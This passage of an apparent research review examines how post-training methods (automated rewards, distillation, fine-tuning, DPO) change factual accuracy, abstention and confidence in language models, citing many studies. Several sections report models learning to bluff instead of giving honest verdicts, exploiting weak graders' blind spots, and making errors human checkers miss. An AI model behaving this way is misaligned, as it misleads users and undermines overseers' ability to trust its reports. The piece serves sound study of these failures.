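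Just below the threshold, the result depended on whether the reward required a valid attempt. As a control, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward as the checker at the start. On the easier logic puzzles, with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker became much less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest verdicts. Honesty collapsed in all four models trained with the lottery. Because the checker rewarded only valid attempts, the models trained with it got better at making them. Their success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised the current value of pr/b above 1. *Honesty Is a Race* takes its title from the race between the two behaviors, in which attempts have to improve before bluffing replaces them.

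Honesty can also dip at first when the ratio is above 1. With a ratio of 1.25, the programming models' honest verdicts fell nearly to zero and were still recovering when training ended. CORRECT is the right answer for half of the functions, and as a model learns to give that answer for them, it also starts giving it for the buggy ones. Training one model only on buggy functions removed the dip, but within 30 steps that model called every correct function buggy.

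A very high reward for honest verdicts causes the same mistake. At a ratio of 2, the two programming models judged 79% and 78% of correct functions to be correct. At a ratio of 3, they did so for only 45% and 52%, which means they wrongly called about half of the correct functions buggy.

A probe suggests that the bluffing models could still tell the cases apart. The researchers fitted it to a model's internal activations on the easier logic puzzles before training, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed. When a puzzle with a derivable conclusion was paired at random with one without, the probe still scored the derivable one higher in 92 to 99% of pairs. However, the scores had shifted. At its original cut-off, the probe classified 55 to 98% of the non-derivable puzzles as derivable, just as the models did.

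Keeping pr/b above 1 discourages bluffing about programs, but it would encourage guessing on factual questions such as birthdays. The roles are reversed in the paper's abstention task, where the guaranteed reward goes to "I don't know" and the attempt is an answer to a school mathematics problem. A high ratio keeps the model answering, and a collapse means that it claims ignorance of problems it could solve. The paper's honesty score for this task is the share of problems answered.

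### Weak graders and weak raters

Models can also learn to exploit automated graders, much as they exploit hurried people. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs on medical questions in which a language model scored answers against a checklist. The rate at which a weak grader gave credit that stronger graders would have refused started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This happened with student models of three sizes. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, they kept rising until training ended. In the rater arithmetic, the weak grader's *a* rose during training, as it did for the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

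Models do not always learn to exploit a grader's blind spot. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance by the grader rose while correctness fell when exploits were common at the start (a level of 0.5), but both rose at a level of 0.1. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that exploitation increases with the number of prompts on which the same trick works, although the learning rate affects whether exploitation grows or shrinks during training. A confident tone could work as a trick on almost any factual question, so a grader that favours confidence may be especially easy to exploit.

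Models can learn their first exploits through distillation. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the six began exploiting the grader within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

Models may learn to make errors that people miss even when the grader has the right answers. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters to answer questions about images, rewarding it only for matching reference answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 77.3%. Ten people then examined 100 erroneous image descriptions from each version of the model without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70% of the errors from the original model but only 60% of those from the trained one.

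This is probably because training removed a larger share of the obvious errors than of the elusive ones. The researchers had used human judgments to separate obvious errors, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, from elusive ones, such as wrongly calling a boat wooden. Training cut the error rate from 47% to 19% on obvious items and from 67% to 43% on elusive ones. If the test had the same mix of items as the whole dataset, elusive errors would have risen from about 48% to 59% of all errors. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing questions that both versions of their model got wrong. Pang and colleagues made no such comparison, so their result doesn't show that the trained model became more persuasive, even though a person checking its descriptions would catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

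The researchers also tested a remedy that penalizes wrong answers more heavily when people find the question hard to check. The penalty is proportional to the error rate of people who judged the same item. Accuracy rose slightly further, to 79.0%, and people caught 77.2% of the errors.

### Payoffs or the identity of the judge

The results from Wei and colleagues are the best evidence that the way a reward scores answers affects factual accuracy. The binary and three-valued rewards differed only in the score for abstaining, and no human rated any answer under either. An automated reward can therefore cause a model to make more factual errors, and changing the score for abstaining can prevent this.

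The grader's accuracy also matters. When the researchers kept the three-valued payoffs but replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right, probably because the rule rejected right answers with unexpected wording. Under these payoffs, if a grader rejects at least half of all right answers, answering never has a positive expected reward, however much the model knows. Graders that accept wrong answers can instead train a model to make up answers.

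Wei and colleagues also trained the models with RLHF. When Llama answered from memory, its error rate rose from 53.1% to 57.8%, its abstention rate rose from 14.8% to 21.5%, and its share of correct answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. Qwen barely changed. RLHF raised errors less than the binary reward did, and in a different way. This is still not a fair test of human against automated judgment, because the two methods score answers differently and give the judge different information. A fair test would give people and programs the same information and the same scoring rule.

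Models can stop abstaining even without a reward. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to imitate the reference answers, it stopped abstaining altogether, and its share of wrong answers rose to 75.2%, higher than with either RLHF or the binary reward.

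## Experiments on distillation and training data

The Llama model that stopped abstaining had learned only from correct reference answers, but it still gave wrong answers more often. Leo Gao in 2021 and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in 2023 had similarly warned that training a model to reproduce answers it has no way of knowing teaches it to guess. Distillation and changes to the pretraining data are the two explanations that don't involve rewards.

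### How copying can teach guessing

Suppose a student model is fine-tuned on a teacher's answers about where obscure authors were born, and every answer names a town. The student has no information about these authors. Before fine-tuning, it gives "I don't know" a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% over various towns.

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answers. The student could achieve this by memorising each author's birthplace, but that takes many repetitions, and it is quicker to stop saying "I don't know". If "I don't know" starts with a probability of 50%, moving that 50% to the towns in proportion to their existing probabilities doubles the probability of each of the teacher's answers. Without the student learning any birthplaces, the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, falls by ln 2, or about 0.69,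 per answer.

Suppose the student can reliably answer 40 of 100 new questions. Before fine-tuning, it would have guessed on 30 of the other 60 and abstained on the rest. With one guess in ten correct, it would have got 43 questions right and 27 wrong. If it guesses every time after fine-tuning, it gets 46 right and 54 wrong. Its errors double and its accuracy rises slightly, much as they would under a binary reward.

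*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on four-option questions. The training answers were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. The model learned a default guess from the unfamiliar examples. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

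Training can also make "I don't know" a model's default answer to unfamiliar questions. When the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know" in the training data, the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random did not work, because the model then abstained regardless of whether a question was familiar. A teacher model that can answer more questions than its student will rarely reply "I don't know" to the ones the student can't answer.

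Kang and colleagues found similar default responses with reinforcement learning. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward was +2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, but it abstained when abstaining was not penalized.

### Copying a chatbot's style

In an earlier experiment with a commercial model as the teacher, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's.

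Factual accuracy went the other way. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

The drop in the second row suggests that distillation made the model less factual, but some of it may come from the scoring, which required an exact match with the reference answer. A model that has learned to chat may give the right name inside a longer sentence, which would be marked wrong. The scores also don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

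The third row does not fit the guessing account well. ChatGPT also wrote those answers and presumably included facts that the smaller models lacked, yet accuracy rose. The training examples closely resembled the test questions, so they may have taught the models the expected form for giving facts they already had. Gudibande and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, which gave the models little chance to memorise new facts.

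### What new facts do to old ones

Memorising turns out to matter a lot. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts by whether Google's PaLM 2-S model already knew them. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. Each time they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers. They then divided the questions into four categories:

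- Highly known (24%): the most likely answer was always right.
- Maybe known (23%): the most likely answer was sometimes right.
- Weakly known (17%): only random samples were ever right.
- Unknown (36%): no answer was right.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on questions outside the training data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy.

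The harm appeared later in training. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised all the training data, the accuracy of a version trained only on unknown facts had fallen from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8%, and its accuracy on highly known questions had fallen from 95.6% to 55.8%. A version trained only on highly known facts lost just half a point. In a regression across all the runs, learning a dataset of only unknown facts lowered accuracy by about eight points, or three points on types of question absent from the training data.

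Replacing the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the loss of accuracy on the questions the model answered. When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right at its peak and 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. With the new labels, it answered 58.7% of the questions at its peak and 55.6% after 50 passes, and 61.8% of those answers were right both times. At the peak, the labels therefore reduced wrong answers from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and right answers from 43% to about 36%.

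### Guessing or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues took their results as support for the view that the model learns a habit of giving ungrounded answers. A 2026 follow-up by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, points to another cause. The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers left out the new facts.

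To find the cause, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. In both cases the model had to assert something it could not have known, so if the cause were a general habit of guessing, both should have reduced accuracy equally. After 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with plausible names and 2.1 points with codes. After a million, the losses were 39 points and at most 4. Names that mixed plausible and random parts led to losses in between.

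The researchers attribute this to interference. A network stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it slightly more likely to place Milan there. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

This is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model might learn to guess about things that look like codes without changing how it answers questions about real towns. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the model had originally learned. If a student model started making up birthplaces for authors it had learned nothing about, its score on such a test wouldn't fall. Distillation could cause both interference, which lowers accuracy on old facts,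 and a guessing habit, which turns abstentions into errors on facts the model never learned.

Self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself, cut the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2 while the model still learned the new facts. Losses were also smaller with realistic data. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, lowered accuracy on related facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while accuracy with the penalty reached 85.2%. Newer models can evidently still lose facts during SFT, but developers can avoid most of the loss with little extra effort.

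### Reasoning traces and the student's own outputs

Current distillation often copies a teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five models that had learned only from reasoning traces, four of them from DeepSeek R1's. All five had lower average accuracy on two factual tests than their base models. The models' internal activations also carried less information about whether an answer was likely to be right.

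The teacher's rewards may be partly responsible for the student's factual errors. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation and incorrectly afterwards. It attributes many of these failures, mostly on questions that required recalling a fact, to overconfidence that the teacher had acquired from RLVR. This is an interpretation, because the researchers reached it by reading outputs and having a language model find similar cases, without a controlled comparison.

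A grader that checks only the final answer can let false claims into the training data, because a trace can contain false statements and still end in a right answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that up to 55% of the sentences in such traces were hallucinated, depending on the model. A model trained on its own outputs then became more likely to repeat the falsehoods. On 39 questions that offered the true statement as an alternative, the model chose it 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass. It chose the false statement 8 times before and 14 times after, though the sample is small.

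Traces that contain false claims also end in wrong answers more often. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that 41.4% of traces without invented facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with them. Some of this gap is probably because harder questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers.

In a newer approach, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. This should reduce the mismatch between the teacher's knowledge and what the student can produce. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), however, studies a version in which the teacher is the same model with extra help, such as a worked solution, so the student copies the confidence of a model that was given the answer.

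With one such method, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight of the paper's comparisons because accuracy rose more, although Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of training widens it. They have stronger evidence that stated confidence became less informative. On a tool-use test, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, since the model's stated confidence was now almost always near 100%.

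The proposed remedy is to replace the confidence figure in the training text with the student model's measured success rate over several attempts. This reduced miscalibration and left accuracy about the same or higher. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers have so far done little to test whether good calibration survives distillation into a smaller model that acts as an agent.

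### Smaller models and different pretraining data

A smaller model can store fewer facts, so it should make more errors if it answers just as readily. A table in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) allows a comparison within two model families:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.6% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 44.0% | 12.0% | 50% |
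| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.0% | 54.6% | 17.4% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 61.6% | 6.2% | 66% |

The larger model had more knowledge in both families, but the larger Qwen model also abstained less and so gave more wrong answers. Size affects knowledge fairly predictably, but its effect on how often a model guesses is much less predictable. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) found that larger models in the Pythia family of base models hallucinated more when writing biographies of popular people. Weak models often repeat themselves when they run out of facts, and a repeated sentence adds no new false claim.

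There is less evidence on pretraining data, because a proper test requires training at least two models from scratch. Heavy use of synthetic data should harm recall of rare facts most, since the model generating the text can reproduce only what it has learned and is likely to favour common material. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work in which repeated training on model-written text made rare content progressively disappear. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that a particular release lost facts this way. Filtering should mainly affect the subjects it removes.

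Later knowledge cutoffs are a less likely explanation, because adding recent text does not by itself remove older facts. It could increase errors on an old test only if it displaced text about those facts or used up capacity in a small model. If so, when a developer trains two base models of equal size with different cutoffs, the one with the later cutoff should make more errors, but only on older facts.

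### The case of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports their results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column here is the remainder, presumably abstentions:

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
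| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |

Both models did worse than o4-mini, which was wrong on 75% of SimpleQA and 36% of PersonQA. OpenAI had earlier reported 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, about the same as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI said the two models' worse results were expected because smaller models know less about the world than larger frontier models and tend to hallucinate more.

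The comparison between the two gpt-oss models supports that explanation fairly well. They have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and OpenAI describes the same data and post-training for both, although training the larger one took almost ten times as much computing. The smaller model was nearly as good at competition mathematics, scoring 91.7% on a 2025 competition against the larger model's 92.5%, but it knew fewer facts and got fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions right. It also abstained less than the larger model on SimpleQA but more on PersonQA, which is why its error rate was 13 points higher on SimpleQA and only 4 points higher on PersonQA.

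Size is less convincing as a full explanation of the gap between gpt-oss and o4-mini. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size, and the models may differ in other ways. The gpt-oss models were trained only on text, mainly science, coding and general knowledge, with hazardous biological material filtered out. Their knowledge ends in June 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), their post-training was similar to o4-mini's, with supervised fine-tuning followed by a large amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether they learned from synthetic data or another model's answers.

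*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) found the gpt-oss models stronger in mathematics and physics than in the humanities and professional subjects, and links this to the mix of training data. But it measured 66% for gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which OpenAI reports 90%, so its test setup may have lowered the models' scores.

### Finding the stage where errors begin

Comparing checkpoints saved during training can show whether errors come from these causes or from rewards. The base model needs a few worked examples in its prompt to answer test questions, because it has not learned to follow instructions. If it is less accurate than its predecessor's base model, the cause is its size or its pretraining. If errors first rise after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the likely cause is the fine-tuning data. Rewards are the most likely cause only if the SFT version is still as accurate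 and as cautious as its predecessor's SFT version.

Olmo 3's public checkpoints let Karouzos and colleagues measure how much the answers to a prompt varied in meaning after each stage of training. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT on reasoning traces from two teachers. Preference training then removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored about 4. Someone who compared only the base and final models could easily have blamed reinforcement learning for the loss. Less varied answers are not necessarily less true, so the result is not direct evidence about factual errors.

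Outsiders cannot run this check on gpt-oss because OpenAI released only the finished models. Even when every checkpoint is available, a rise in errors during SFT would rule out only the student's own rewards as the cause. Olmo 3's teachers had themselves gone through reinforcement learning, so their rewards could still have affected the student through the answers it was trained on. Testing this would require training two copies of the same student, one on answers the teacher wrote before its reinforcement learning and one on answers it wrote afterwards.

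## Comparisons of released open-weight checkpoints

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1, is the most closely studied model family with public checkpoints. Its checkpoints come from three successive training stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR. One research group has measured how often these checkpoints abstain, and another how often they are confidently wrong.

### Abstention at each stage of Tülu 3

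AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary detail. In one, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that SFT and DPO raised recall above the base model's level for most kinds of question, and accuracy on answerable questions mostly rose too. RLVR then lowered recall, and results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent. The drop fits the automated-grader explanation, since RLVR rewarded right answers to mathematics problems and compliance with instructions that a program can check. It also agrees with the "Hallucination Tax" experiments, in which training on mathematics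 made models refuse fewer unanswerable questions.

Questions with missing context were the exception, as recall on these fell sharply during SFT, before any reward was involved. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such examples. *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers' report, shows that the data did include other prompts a model should not simply answer, such as incomplete or indeterminate requests. The developers chose these with the help of a taxonomy that also underlies CoCoNot, the source of some AbstentionBench questions. Part of the gain in recall may therefore come from training on prompts that resemble the test.

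AbstentionBench's better-known finding is that reasoning models abstain 24% less on average than their non-reasoning counterparts. The average covers two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. The DeepSeek model learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs and had no reinforcement learning of its own. The 24% figure is therefore at least partly evidence about distillation, although people often cite it as evidence against reinforcement learning.

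The two models' written reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 tokens up to 4,096 made it more accurate, but its recall stayed flat or fell. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed results. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, so some of the lost caution can evidently be recovered without retraining.

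### Confident errors at each stage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested the same Tülu 3 stages on 22,267 factual questions from two public datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 0.95 (a geometric mean). The last two columns here follow from their figures:

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate among confident answers | Share of the total rise in confident errors |
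|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% of questions | 63 answers | 4% | – |
| SFT | 13.3% | 258 | 8% | 25% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% | 46% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 852 | 13% | 29% |

DPO added the largest number of confident errors, 363 of the 789. SFT had the largest relative effect, multiplying the count by 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR. The same four counts can therefore support blaming either SFT or DPO.

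These are all confident errors, which made up less than 4% of the answers even at the end. If a model gives the same wrong name before and after training, but the probability it assigns to that name rises from 60% to 97%, the count goes up by one even though the model has stated no new falsehood. Training also made the model more confident when it was right. The final checkpoint gave about 6,300 confident answers, compared with 1,500 from the base model. At the base model's error rate, 6,300 confident answers would include about 265 errors. The other 590 or so reflect that confident answers became more likely to be wrong.

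Even a well-calibrated model could make some of those errors, because a typical answer is three tokens long, and three tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.86. But this can't explain why the error rate among confident answers tripled, because the threshold was the same at every stage and the answers stayed about the same length.

Two annotators checked 500 confident errors from other models in the study and confirmed that 493 were genuine errors, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. When Huang and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models the same questions ten more times, they repeated 68% of the confident errors unchanged. Kalai and colleagues tested a method on commercial models in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. That method would miss most errors of this kind.

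### Problems with the figures

Huang and colleagues give no overall accuracy for the Tülu 3 stages, and their figures for other models conflict. For Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, one table shows accuracy falling from 55.3% to 45.6% after post-training. But a breakdown of the same test by dataset shows it rising, from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. The paper therefore does not establish whether post-training increased the total number of wrong answers.

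The count of confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model also varies between tables, from 23 to 63. The choice of count changes the headline figures for how many times errors multiplied, but hardly affects each training stage's share of the rise. With a base count of 23, SFT, DPO and RLVR account for 28%, 44% and 28% of the rise.

Prompt format also had a large effect. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B made 637 confident errors with its normal chat formatting and 108 without it, compared with 18 for its base model. Removing the formatting therefore left 15% of the rise over the base model, compared with 34% for Qwen3 8B and 51% for Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights. They may still be right in a looser sense, because a chat template probably has this effect only on a model that has learned to respond to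 it. They did not test this by giving the base models chat formatting.

### Why preference training might raise confidence

Huang and colleagues trace the effect of DPO to its loss function. For one pair of answers, the loss is

−ln σ(m)

where m is the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), the same curve that turns reward gaps into predicted preferences. The slope of the loss is −σ(−m). It is −0.5 when the gap is zero and about −0.02 when the gap is 4, but it never reaches zero, so training always favours widening the gap a little further. If both answers concern a fact that the model never learned, it can still widen the gap by becoming more certain.

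This argument covers only the answers in the training pairs. To test whether the certainty spreads to other questions, the researchers trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B repeatedly on the same preference data. In a second version, they capped the gap, setting a lower cap where the starting model was more uncertain.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Accuracy | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy |
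|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 1,612 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

Preference training alone, using ordinary DPO, lowered factual accuracy by almost five points between the first pass and the tenth, and the cap prevented this drop. A single pass barely changed anything, and the model had already made 1,615 confident errors before training. Tülu 3's developers made only one pass, but over about 271,000 pairs, roughly 90 times as many as Huang and colleagues used, so it is hard to tell which row of the table their training resembles.

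With this mechanism, the gap between the two answers keeps widening in the same way whether the preferred one was chosen by a person, by a program or at random.

### Who labelled the preference pairs

Although DPO added the most confident errors, the Tülu 3 results do not directly support the human-approval explanation, because people did not rate the answers. According to *Tulu 3*, the developers collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each one from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. They made about 20,000 further pairs without a judge by loosening one requirement in a prompt and using the answer to the looser version as the rejected one.

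Two of GPT-4o's four ratings are for honesty and truthfulness, which may help explain why DPO did not reduce abstention overall. But because the ratings are averaged, high scores for helpfulness and instruction-following can still outweigh low scores for honesty and truthfulness. For example, if an invented answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 3 for honesty and 2 for truthfulness, while "I don't know" gets 1, 3, 5 and 5, the invented answer has the higher average, 3.75 against 3.5. A judge without a reference answer can also miss falsehoods, since it can mark down only those it recognises.

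The choice of AI judge made little difference. When the developers had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained on each set of labels, average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. Scores on PopQA, the test most relevant to factual recall, ranged from 30.1 to 30.4. The developers ran no comparable test with human labels.

The preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think ranked a large model's answer above a small one's, so they needed no judge. For the Instruct version, which answers without writing out its reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues added pairs judged by a GPT model and ensured that each set of answers included some from weak models. They also added longer conversations in which the final replies came from a strong and a weak model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The larger models tended to give longer answers, and the developers tried to control this bias.

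The DPO stage in these families therefore tests the effect of training on another model's preferences, or on the difference between a strong model and a weak one. Human preferences may still have an indirect influence, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on them. Zephyr, the other family that Huang and colleagues followed stage by stage, also learned from AI feedback. Its confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO, but its answers also grew from about 3 tokens to between 29 and 41. Confidence averaged over a whole sentence depends heavily on how predictable the ordinary words are, so those counts are weak evidence about factual accuracy.

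### Stage effects in Olmo 3

The stage at which a change appears can depend more on the data than on the training method. Olmo 3 Think lost nearly all of its variety of meaning during SFT, but Karouzos and colleagues found a more gradual loss in the Instruct version, which went through the same three kinds of training with different data: 38% of the base model's variety at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at the reinforcement-learning stage. Variety is not accuracy, but the comparison suggests that the shares for Tülu 3 may not carry over to a model family trained on other data.

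Some weaknesses are already present after SFT and change little afterwards. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a customer retention rate. One source supported its estimate with statistics that were sometimes impossible, such as a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. Pradhan and Goley measured how far the model's estimate moved towards that source, on a scale from 0 (following the others) to 1 (following that source completely).

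After SFT, Olmo 3 gave the lone source only 0.02 more influence when its statistics were valid than when they were impossible. The difference was still 0.02 after DPO, then rose to 0.05 after one round of RLVR and 0.06 after a second. Yet when the researchers showed the finished Think model the retention claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, it identified the impossible interval 97% of the time. Because the difference was already small after SFT, preference training and automated rewards cannot have caused this weakness, though they did little to fix it. Pradhan and Goley did not test the base model, so the weakness could come from either pretraining or SFT.

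### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Most reasoning models come without intermediate checkpoints, so researchers compare the finished model with a related one that doesn't reason at length. Yao and colleagues did this for 12 pairs, using SimpleQA and TriviaQA and a language model to grade the answers. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Training of the reasoning model | Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
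|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
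| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1 distilled | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1 distilled | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Distillation only | Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distilled | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation only | Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distilled | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

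Every model that had SFT followed by reinforcement learning (RL) improved on both tests. All three models that had RL without SFT got worse on TriviaQA, and the five distilled models had the lower averages already mentioned. Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by RL generally reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it.

However, three of the four improving pairs do not isolate the effect of training, because the counterpart is not the model the developers started from. Yao and colleagues compared R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3 because the V3 base model was too expensive for them to run. They compared GLM-4-Z1-9B with a chat model because its base model is not public. Qwen3-32B is one set of weights with reasoning switched on or off, so its row shows the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of training. Of the four, only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared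 with its base model, and it gained 0.6 and 2.7 points.

The automated-grader explanation also doesn't predict the steep drops in accuracy after RL alone. Under that explanation, accuracy should stay level or rise slightly while abstentions turn into errors. Lost knowledge is one possible reason for a fall from 45.4% to 15.5%, but Yao and colleagues describe two other problems common in these models. In "flaw repetition", the model repeats the same faulty reasoning in different words, and in "think-answer mismatch", the final answer doesn't follow from the reasoning before it. Either problem can make a model answer incorrectly without having lost the relevant knowledge.

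These scores count only correct answers, so they don't distinguish false answers from abstentions. If V3 had abstained on 20% of SimpleQA and R1 on 5%, V3 would have been wrong on 56.2% of the questions and R1 on 66.5%. The pair with the largest gain on SimpleQA would then also show a factuality regression. These abstention rates are invented, but AbstentionBench gives some reason to suspect that R1 abstains less often than V3.

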